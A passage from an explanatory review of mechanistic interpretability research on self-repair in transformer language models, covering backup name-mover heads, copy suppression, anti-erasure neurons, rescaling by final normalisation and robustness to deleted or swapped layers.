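Both studies used models that are now old and small. More recent work includes newer models, but much of it does not measure the share of a loss that the network repairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. It also tests eight models from other families, including Llama and Gemma, but those tests measure how well its method finds heads missing from an account of a circuit, not how much of a loss each model repairs. Ahmad and colleagues studied models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and claim that repair follows a single rule, under which later components change in proportion to the lost signal. Rushing and Nanda think a single explanation is unlikely.

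*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary passes, without ablation, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In a network like this, removing one layer's output may also remove the next layer's cancellation of it, so we should expect some self-repair even if no part takes over another's job. But the paper found no such pattern in GPT-2, which also shows self-repair, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the whole explanation.

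In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on how repair changes with model size. They used six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again the sentences about Mary and John, scored by the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. In each model they identified the heads that retrieve the right name and set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero. They define repair as the direct contribution they removed minus the fall in the score. This is Rushing and Nanda's formula applied to a set of heads and a difference between two logits.

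Removing the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation to remove a similar contribution from each model. They chose the heads and the ablation strength using 1,000 prompts, then took their measurements on 2,000 new ones. The last column below divides the average repair by the average contribution removed.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed (logits) | Change in score (logits) | Share repaired |
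|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | +0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | +0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | +0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | −0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | −0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | −0.581 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcorrected on average, so the right name ended up further ahead than in the intact model. The three largest made up for less than half of the loss. If a forward pass is supposed to return to the intact score, none of the six models did so exactly, though the 1.4-billion-parameter model came close.

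The share repaired also depends on how much the experimenter removes. In a separate comparison, Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from every model, which took away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits. The 410-million-parameter model then repaired about 80% of the loss, rather than more than all of it as before, and the 12-billion-parameter model repaired about 29%. The percentage is therefore specific to both the model and the ablation.

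Each size has only one trained model, so Gupta and colleagues' error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. The sharp drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could partly be an accident of those two runs. Results from a second model family, OPT, make the general trend more believable. For this comparison, Gupta and colleagues did not remove the retrieval heads but damaged them by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, as people do to make models cheaper to run. In OPT, the share repaired fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion. In Pythia, it fell from 45% at the smallest size to 9% at the largest, though not steadily.

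Repair was also weaker when the damage was widespread. Gupta and colleagues switched off a random half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model, and average repair stayed around zero at every model size. That half probably included many of the heads that would otherwise have done the repairing.

The 32% for Pythia-6.9B and the 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported for a model of about the same size come from very different experiments. McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time on factual prompts and replaced its output with outputs from other prompts. Gupta and colleagues removed several heads with the same function and replaced their outputs with zeros. Removing similar heads together may also remove some that could have compensated for the others. None of these newer studies repeats Rushing and Nanda's survey of ordinary text on a current model, and the largest model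 in which any of them measured self-repair has 12 billion parameters.

Later heads can react to an ablation even when the share of repair is low. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that Gupta and colleagues left in place, apart from two that suppress the predicted name, added a net 0.071 logits after the ablation. When they repeated the ablation while holding 34 of the most responsive heads at their original outputs, the score fell by 0.878 logits instead of 0.581. The extra fall of 0.297 logits is about four times the net 0.071. When they held the two suppressing heads fixed as well, the score fell by 1.018 logits, more than the 0.851 they had removed, so without these responses the remaining changes in the network would have made the damage worse. The net repair in this model was only 0.270 logits because helpful and harmful reactions partly cancelled.

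## Backup heads: later components that take over a lost function

A network-wide total doesn't explain why a particular later head contributes more after an ablation. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues had already traced how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit, a set of connected components that performs a task, made up of 26 attention heads. Roughly, these heads list the names (Mary, John, John), remove the one that appears twice and output the one that is left.

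### The circuit and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the 12 layers. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write to the stream that this name has occurred before. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route, using the output of previous-token heads.
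2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) fetch this information from the second "John". Their output lowers the name movers' attention to John.
3. The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend mainly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the vector at a name's position early in the pass, multiplied it by a head's output matrix and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

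Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to Mary but lower that name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's prediction less confident, which reduces the training loss when the prediction is wrong.

After the ablation of all three name movers, which cost the right name only 5% of its lead, the negative name movers lowered the lead less than before, and 10.7 even raised it. Several heads that had made a small positive contribution became the largest contributors. From the heads that now mattered most, Wang and colleagues chose eight that had no other role in the circuit and whose effect exceeded a threshold of 2%. They named these the backup name mover heads and examined what each one did in the intact model:

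| Heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to Mary and John and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and copies it |

Wang and colleagues call their choice of these eight heads arbitrary, and the heads don't share a single function. Heads in the same layer don't affect each other, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 can't have changed the output of 9.0 or 9.7. The measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 could still change, because the measurement includes what later MLP layers and the final normalisation do with a head's output. The other six heads come after at least two of the name movers, so they were able to react to the ablation.

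### Copy suppression

In 2022 the mechanism behind this compensation was unclear. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of it by working out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head's role has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
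2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love", because the prediction in the stream matches it.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

McDougall and colleagues named this copy suppression. Much of their evidence comes from multiplying the head's weights together to calculate how it would treat every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other.

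They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They compared this with how far the predictions moved when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average:

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(direct effect replaced)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If copy suppression were all the head did, the first D would be zero and the result would be 100%. The actual result was 76.9%, which measures the head's role on ordinary text, not its share of self-repair.

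In the sentences about Mary and John, the right answer has already appeared, so it is subject to copy suppression. When the name movers write "Mary" to the stream, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to Mary and lower its logit. Without the name movers, there is much less for these heads to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing what the two heads receive from the name movers with output from sentences about unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to Mary and John, with a difference of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

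To find out how much of the repair this explains, they compared each later head's contribution to the right name's lead before the ablation (x) and after it (y):

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y − x)

The sum covers all the later heads. As an invented example, suppose the negative heads' contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.5, the backup heads' contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.0, and nothing else changes. The total repair is 2.5 logits, and the negative heads account for 1.0 of it, or 40%. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads accounted for 39%. This is a share of the repair and not of the lost contribution. (The paper's text describes an ablation of all three name movers, while the caption of its plot mentions only those in layer 9.)

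So well over a third of the self-repair in the best-known case doesn't replace the lost function. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 follow the same rule with and without the ablation, and under that rule they suppress less when there is less to suppress. But suppressing Mary less can only raise 10.7's contribution to zero, so the positive contribution that Wang and colleagues measured must have another source. The head may have started to suppress John.

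Copy suppression can also compensate for the loss of a negative head. In the intact model, head 10.7 lowers a prediction before it reaches head 11.10, leaving less for 11.10 to suppress. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 suppresses more. So when 10.7's contribution is harmful, removing it helps less than its direct effect would suggest. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error to its influence on 11.10.

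### Heads that the name movers hold down

Other heads, including the backup heads, did the rest of the repair by raising the right name's lead. McDougall and colleagues again used the weights to find out why these heads do more after the ablation. For 141 names in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated how a name mover's output after copying a name would change a later head's attention to each name. They found that negative heads attend more to a name that the name movers have copied, while backup heads attend less to it. Since the two kinds of head also have opposite effects on the logit, the ablation raises the right name's lead in both cases:

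| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers' effect on attention to Mary | Raise it | Lower it |
| Effect of attending to Mary on its logit | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Result of ablating the name movers | Less suppression of Mary | More copying of Mary |

The backup heads therefore seem able to copy Mary all along, but the name movers' output keeps them from attending to that name. The obvious candidate for the cause is the part of this output that points along Mary's unembedding vector and so raises Mary's logit.

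McDougall and colleagues tested this by removing that part from the output of the name movers and of 10.7. They passed the change only to the later heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Most of the backup heads contributed about as much as before, so something else in the output, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify, must be suppressing them. Head 10.7 does respond to the prediction, but even its choice between Mary and John depended slightly more on the rest of the name movers' output.

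### Three kinds of spare part

Redundancy is common in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that researchers can remove most of a model's attention heads with little loss of performance. But a network can keep working without some of its parts for several reasons, and whether it is correcting an error depends on the reason.

A backup component may run all the time, even when nothing has been removed. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one produces it. Removing one circuit doesn't change the answer, even though no other component reacts to the removal. If two heads instead each add 2 to Mary's logit lead, removing one cuts the lead from 4 to 2. The model still picks Mary, but self-repair is zero because nothing made up for the loss.

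Alternatively, a spare part may start when another part fails, like a generator that switches on when the mains voltage drops. This requires some way to detect that the result is missing, whatever the reason.

The first part's output may also suppress the spare part. Similarly, an electromagnet holds some fire doors open until its current stops. Because these doors respond to the current rather than to fire, they close as they should in many fires, but they also close during any power cut and stay open if a fire leaves the current on.

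Ablating the first part picks out a spare part that always runs, because its output stays the same. It doesn't distinguish between a part that starts on failure and one that was held down, since both produce more. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to separate the answer from the rest of the first part's output:

| Experiment | Part that always runs | Part that starts when the answer is missing | Part held down by something else in the first part's output |
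|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first part | No change | Produces more | Produces more |
| Ablate the first part but supply the answer from elsewhere | No change | Stays quiet | Produces more |
| Leave the first part's output in place but remove the answer from it | No change | Produces more | Stays quiet |

These predictions differ only if something other than the answer suppresses the backup head. Earlier heads affect a later head only through the residual stream, so a head that the answer suppresses is the same as a head that becomes active when the answer is missing.

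McDougall and colleagues came close to the experiment in the last row when they removed Mary's unembedding direction. Most backup heads hardly changed, which suggests they are more like the fire door than the generator. This isn't conclusive, because the name movers' output may also identify Mary in a form that doesn't affect the logit, and the backup heads may respond to that. The experiment in the second row would help settle the question. If the right name were already in the stream and the backup heads copied it again, its lead would end up larger than it was originally.

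The three kinds can also occur together. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 must be parts that always run, while several heads in the next two layers do more when the name movers are removed. The name movers are also partly redundant, since three heads do the same job at the same time.

### Why a model would have backups

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, though it is weaker there than in GPT-2 small. Dropout may not explain this difference, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, whereas Pythia uses two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues suggest that sharing the matrix might encourage suppression.

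McGrath and colleagues conjecture that accidental failures during training are the cause. If they are right, copies of a model saved at different points in training should show some heads losing a function and others taking it over. McGrath and colleagues present no such evidence and stress that the idea needs further research.

It is also hard to explain how training could produce heads that serve only as emergency backups. Training improves a head according to how its output affects the prediction, so a head that almost never contributed would get little training in its job. But Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes move names when nothing has been ablated. They are backups only on the sentences about Mary and John, where the name movers usually move the name first. This fits the view of Wang and colleagues, who thought training was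 unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts but expected redundancy to appear when researchers study a single narrow task.

The negative heads also help on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident, and that removing head 10.7's direct effect makes the model underconfident. A head that prevents overconfidence reduces the model's errors, so training could produce it even if no component ever failed. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may not be why the head first formed. It may have formed to counteract earlier heads that copy words too readily, but its part in self-repair is a by-product under either explanation.

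McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible cause, without explaining how it would work. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. If a function is spread over many such directions and heads, removing one head might not eliminate it. This would explain why some of the function survives, but not why a later head does more than before. The later head would do more only if the missing output also changed what that head reads.

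### The iterative inference hypothesis

A more general explanation is that backups result from how the whole network makes predictions. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream at each layer is a guess at the final output, which the layer changes to reduce the remaining error. Klaus Greff and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for other kinds of neural network in 2017, and Rushing and Nanda applied it to self-repair.

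In this account, an early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a task needs doing, such as moving a name. Several later heads can do it. The first one to read the signal does the task and probably writes a second signal that the task is complete, and the others then do nothing. If an experimenter ablates that first head, the original signal is still in the stream but the completion signal is missing, so the next capable head does the task without any component having to detect the damage.

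A layer can't measure the error in the current guess, because it has no access to the true next token when it runs. Training has only shaped the layer so that its changes usually improve the guess on text like the training data. An ablated pass may contain combinations of vectors that never occurred in training, and the same changes may then help less or make the guess worse.

The way predictions develop across layers gives the hypothesis general support. When researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, the result often resembles the final prediction, and the resemblance tends to increase with each layer. Models can also remain fairly accurate without their last layer. These findings show that many components contribute to a prediction, but not that later components respond to what earlier ones left undone, because layers that each added a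 fixed share of the answer would produce the same pattern.

Rushing and Nanda therefore looked for heads that respond to signs that the task is already complete. They recorded a head's output during a forward pass, then ran the pass again with that output added to the stream before the head read it. If the output includes such a sign, the head should do less the second time, and some heads did. In GPT-2 medium, they added the output of head 21.1 at one, three and five times its normal strength, and the head's direct effect fell further each time. They call heads like this self-repressing.

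The result fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. A copy suppression head would attend more or less to a word depending on what is in the stream, without any general signal of completion. The head also reads a normalised copy of the stream, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else it reads. This could weaken the head's response even if the added vector carried no relevant information. Adding random vectors of the same size would be one way to check. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grows when their own output is added to their input, and heads that did some of both. A signal of completion should instead reduce a head's direct effect.

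The other experiment tested the backup heads directly. It replaced the residual stream they read with the one the name movers read, which has the same effect as zeroing the output of every attention head and MLP layer between the name movers and the backup heads. The backup heads then started to move names.

The transplant shows that the information in the stream before the name movers run is enough to make the backup heads copy a name, so no component in between has to detect a failure and switch them on. But the transplant removes the name movers' output along with everything else, including whatever suppresses the backup heads. We would therefore expect the same result whether the name movers write a general completion signal or merely happen to turn the backup heads' attention away from the name they copy. Finding a signal that has the same effect on other heads and in other tasks would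 support the first explanation.

Rushing and Nanda give two kinds of evidence against the idea that each layer works on whatever error remains. The first is their informal observation that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If the idea were right, a later layer should make up for these losses too. It is unclear how much weight this observation deserves, because previous-token heads work mainly by supplying other heads with information, and a measure based on direct effects can miss the repair of that role.

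Rushing and Nanda's second objection is that some tasks need several heads in a fixed order. The S-inhibition heads can only direct attention away from John after earlier heads have detected that the name occurs twice, and the name movers in turn need the S-inhibition heads' output. A later head can copy a name if the information is still in the stream, but it can't easily redo a sequence of steps in the few remaining layers. Rushing and Nanda think that many heads may not work iteratively, either because their task is too basic to leave to whichever head comes next or because it is too complicated for several heads to learn.

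## Erasure and normalisation: repair without a replacement

After an ablation, a logit can recover part of its loss even if no later component does the missing component's job. An opposing component may lower the logit less than before, or the final normalisation may divide the residual stream by a smaller number. Both effects count as self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's formula.

### Erasure by single neurons

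Rushing and Nanda explain the first effect with an early component P and a later component N. P adds x to a token's logit. N responds to P's output and adds −0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. If an experimenter replaces P's output with zeros, N may have nothing left to cancel, and its contribution goes to zero too. The logit then falls by 0.3x although P's direct effect was x, so the formula gives −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x of self-repair. N's cancelling of P is erasure, and the loss of that cancelling after the ablation is anti-erasure.

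If x is 2, the pair adds 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 to the logit before the ablation and nothing after it. By the formula, later changes made up for 70% of P's contribution, yet the model has lost the pair's entire contribution to the logit. N would also cancel most of an increase in P's contribution, which a component that steered the logit towards the right answer would not do. If P's contribution rises from 2 to 3 and N keeps the same proportion, N's contribution goes from −1.4 to −2.1, and the logit rises by 0.3 instead of 1.

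To establish erasure, an experimenter has to ablate P and check that N's contribution changes, because a negative contribution from N isn't enough. Suppose a component earlier than both causes P to raise the logit by x and N to lower it by 0.7x, and N doesn't depend on P's output. The two contributions still partly cancel on ordinary text, but ablating P leaves N's contribution at −0.7x, so the logit falls by the full x.

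McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda then looked for it in single neurons. Their main example is head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They replaced the head's output with its outputs on unrelated text and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose contribution rose the most. This selection guarantees a rise, but the neuron could have started at zero or above, as a backup neuron would. Most of these neurons started below zero and ended closer to it, as anti-erasure predicts.

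On the same tokens, the MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit in the intact model, often by a lot, and it raised it more after the head was ablated. The measurements of single neurons show that at least some of this increase came from neurons in the layer that now lowered the logit less. Someone who measured only whole layers would have missed this and might have concluded that the layer was taking over from the head.

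A few neurons do much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models, on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, they ablated head 30.8, and on more than 40% of these tokens a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also report, from informal inspection, that the repair by the top few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's.

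Such sums can be misleading, because many other neurons also react to the ablation and their changes largely cancel. If three neurons add 0.5 to the logit and the rest together subtract 0.2, the layer's net repair is 0.3, and the three neurons account for 167% of it. In each of the four models, roughly 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly changed. Most of the other 40% changed by small amounts that added up to a considerable total. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons (of 4,096) that repaired most accounted for only about half of the layer's total change, counting increases and decreases both as positive.

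The Llama-7B result is also stronger evidence that a few neurons account for the repair than that they repair by anti-erasure. In the other three models, the neurons that repaired most had typically been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top neuron. The others had not usually been lowering that logit, so something other than anti-erasure must explain most of what they added.

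The neurons that contribute to repair also vary from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the most repair for head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and, for each token, listed the ten neurons that contributed most. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists, although the same ones often recurred within a single prompt. Neurons dedicated to repair should appear much more often.

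The variation makes more sense if each neuron suppresses its own group of related tokens, and suppresses them less when the model predicts them less strongly. Earlier work on GPT-2 models identified suppression neurons of this kind, and Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection but do not test it. Such neurons could be useful in an undamaged model, as copy suppression is. McGrath and colleagues suggest that late MLP layers may also manage memory by clearing information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Either function would produce anti-erasure under ablation, even if the model never needed to repair itself.

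### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head and held every later component at its original output, so that only the scale factor of the final normalisation could change. The logit still recovered a significant part of its drop, although they had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. No later component reads its output, so an ablation changes the final residual stream r only by h, the replacement output minus the original one. Let u be the token's unembedding vector, S the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the scale factor after it. The two logits are:

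old logit = r·u / S

new logit = (r + h)·u / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old scale factor, is ΔDE = h·u / S. Substituting this into the second line gives a new logit of (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), where "logit" is the old one. Subtracting the old logit gives the total change:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the effect of rescaling on the logit the model already had. The second is the head's lost contribution, which is also rescaled. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, which simplifies to:

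self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. The first term in the formula for Δlogit is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, or 58% of the head's contribution. A 2% change in scale can offset this much of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is 30 times the head's contribution.

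Other logits and ratios give very different results for the same head:

| Logit before | S/S′ | Change in direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.02 | −0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 1.04 | −0.5 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.02 | −0.5 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 1.02 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

With a ratio of 1.04, the logit ends up higher than it was before the ablation. In the last row, the correct token starts with a below-average score, and rescaling lowers it further. Rescaling multiplies the gap between any two tokens' scores by the same factor, so it widens the lead of whichever token is ahead after the ablation, even if that token is wrong.

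The scale factor is proportional to the stream's length, so S/S′ exceeds one when the ablation shortens the stream. If b is the head's output and a is the rest of the stream, zero ablation changes the squared length from |a|² + 2a·b + |b|² to |a|². This shortens the stream unless b points strongly enough against a to make 2a·b + |b|² negative. Even a head whose output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream adds some length.

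Resample ablation replaces the original output with another nonzero vector. When the two are equally long, the residual stream gets shorter only if the original was better aligned with the rest of the stream than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda expect this to be common for heads with a high direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same token.

They measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

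For another head in the last layer of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. No later component could have caused this. Removing a head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, which makes the ratio about 1.05. In the example with a logit of 15, that is more than enough to overcorrect. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other methods did for one head in the last layer, but about as much as they did for another.

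### The estimate of 30%

To estimate how much normalisation contributes to each head's self-repair, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. They attributed the remainder to the final normalisation. On the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest, this remainder averaged around 30% of the direct effect across many layers.

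They treat this figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Heads in the same layer differed greatly, and the average depends on the limits of 0% and 100% they set on each token's percentage. The lower limit raises the average because tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse count as 0%. The upper limit reduces it because a fivefold overcorrection counts as 100%.

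Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% in two ways, as a share of the direct effect and as a share of self-repair. Their calculation gives a share of the direct effect. The two shares can be very different. If a head's direct effect is 1.0, later changes restore 0.6 and rescaling supplies 0.3 of that, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the scale factor's importance another way. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and calculated the effect on the correct token's logit twice, once with the scale factor frozen and once with it recomputed. Over 1,000 passages of text, the average difference between the two was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).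 This confirms that freezing the scale gives a poor estimate of how the logit changes when a head's output is missing. The 49% isn't a share of self-repair, because it counts differences in either direction and covers all tokens.

Baroni and colleagues also removed normalisation from four GPT-2 models. They replaced the changing scale factor of one normalisation layer at a time with a constant, and trained the model further before moving on to the next. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the difference between the two calculations was exactly zero, because the scale couldn't change. On text without unfamiliar tokens, the models' prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best version with normalisation. On unfiltered text, the largest model failed badly on very few passages.

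These GPT-2 models could therefore predict most text almost as well without normalisation, so their ordinary performance doesn't depend on any repair that rescaling provides. Any self-repair in the altered models would have to come from their heads and MLP layers. Repeating Rushing and Nanda's measurements on the altered models would give a more direct estimate of how much repair remains without rescaling, though the additional training may have changed other parts of the models.

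### A second normalisation, inside attention heads

Each attention head also normalises its attention weights, using a softmax to turn the positions' scores into weights that add up to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide the effect of removing a score. In the paper's example, a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If an experimenter removes the first score, the softmax raises the second weight to 1, and the output is still 1. Without this redistribution, the output would have fallen to 0.5. The output changes only if the experimenter removes both of the first two scores.

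Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds they chose to obtain a set of cases to plot. Here the compensation happens inside a single head and relies on another position holding the same information. No later component has to react, but the compensation can make the earlier components that determine the scores look less important than they are.

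### Does restoration show a mechanism for repair?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but the results on normalisation made them doubt this. Engineers include normalisation to keep training stable, and it rescales the stream in every forward pass, whether or not anyone has ablated a component. If it can restore part of a logit, restoration alone doesn't show that training has produced a mechanism for repair.

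This inference is sound because a single counterexample refutes the claim that restoration always comes from a repair mechanism. Before the learned weights apply, normalisation does hold the length of the normalised stream practically constant across ablations. But the logit doesn't return to a constant value. As the worked examples show, it may stay too low, end up too high or move further away, depending on its size and on how much the stream shrinks.

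Rushing and Nanda also suggest a stronger conclusion, that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting results of putting a model into internal states it never encountered in training. Their two mechanisms give less support to this conclusion. The scale factor varies between ordinary inputs too, and a 2% change is probably well within its normal range. Erasure neurons also oppose earlier components when nothing has been ablated. An ablation changes what both mechanisms act on, and they could produce the same apparent repair even if the model could reach the ablated state on real text. Zero ablation fits the stronger conclusion better, because it can shorten the stream by an unusual amount.

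Training can also produce components that use normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports "entropy neurons" in several model families. These neurons write largely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they barely affect any logit directly, but they change the length of the stream and therefore the scale of all the logits. If one of them comes after an ablated head and responds to its absence, some of the rescaling is a trained component's reaction. This can't happen when the ablated head is in the last layer of a Pythia model, because no neuron reads that head's output, so the case for calling rescaling a side effect is strongest there.

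Rushing and Nanda accept that rescaling leaves most self-repair unexplained, and they don't claim that all self-repair is a by-product. Ahmad and colleagues attribute only a few percent of it to rescaling, but they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

The pattern of changes after an ablation also supports the reply. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't make one attention layer contribute much more while the others stay almost the same, which is what happened in McGrath and colleagues' example of the Hydra effect. The contribution of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small changed from negative to positive, which neither rescaling nor anti-erasure can cause.

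But ruling out rescaling doesn't show that the rest of the repair comes from a mechanism whose purpose is repair. In Pythia-160M, anti-erasure accounted for some of the apparent increase in a helpful MLP layer's contribution. An experimenter can exclude rescaling by freezing the scale factor during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda recommend, and can exclude anti-erasure by counting only the part of each contribution that rises above zero. The experimenter would still have to show that the remaining increase depends on the loss of the right answer, and not on some other change the ablation made to the stream.

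## Recovery from noise, missing layers and corrupted input

Under Flint's definition, a system's robustness depends on which disturbances it recovers from. Besides removing heads and attention layers, researchers have deleted whole layers, run layers in the wrong order, shifted the residual stream and damaged the prompt itself. The model often gives nearly the same answer as before, but in some cases this may be because the disturbance was too small to change the answer, rather than because the model corrected for it.

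### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of The Pile. They removed one layer at a time, both attention heads and MLP, so that the next layer received the previous layer's residual stream unchanged. In another experiment, they swapped two neighbouring layers. They mainly measured how often the altered model's most probable next token matched the intact model's.

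Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72–95% of their predictions, and that models with more layers kept more. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions and left the model spreading its probability over a great many tokens. They think the first layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The middle layers tolerated deletion and swapping well, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

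In a residual network (ResNet), a type of image network, each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that ResNets still work after layers are deleted, even if they were trained without randomly dropping layers, while image networks without the running sum do not. Belrose, Furman and colleagues describe this result in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) and repeat the experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised the prediction error almost imperceptibly.

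The running sum explains much of this robustness. Deleting a layer from a ResNet or a transformer removes one term from the sum, and the next layer still receives all the others. In a network without the sum, the deleted layer's output would have been the next layer's only input. Lad and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble, in which many small subnetworks contribute to the answer and removing one rarely changes it.

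But a prediction can survive without any self-repair if the token's lead was large enough, and it can change despite repair. Suppose the predicted token leads by 0.1 logits, deleting a layer takes away 0.5, and later layers restore 0.3. The token ends up 0.1 behind, so the prediction counts as lost even though the network repaired 60% of the damage. Lad and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which detects smaller changes but still compares only final outputs. Their results show how much damage a missing layer does, but they don't separate the effect of repair from that of a large initial lead.

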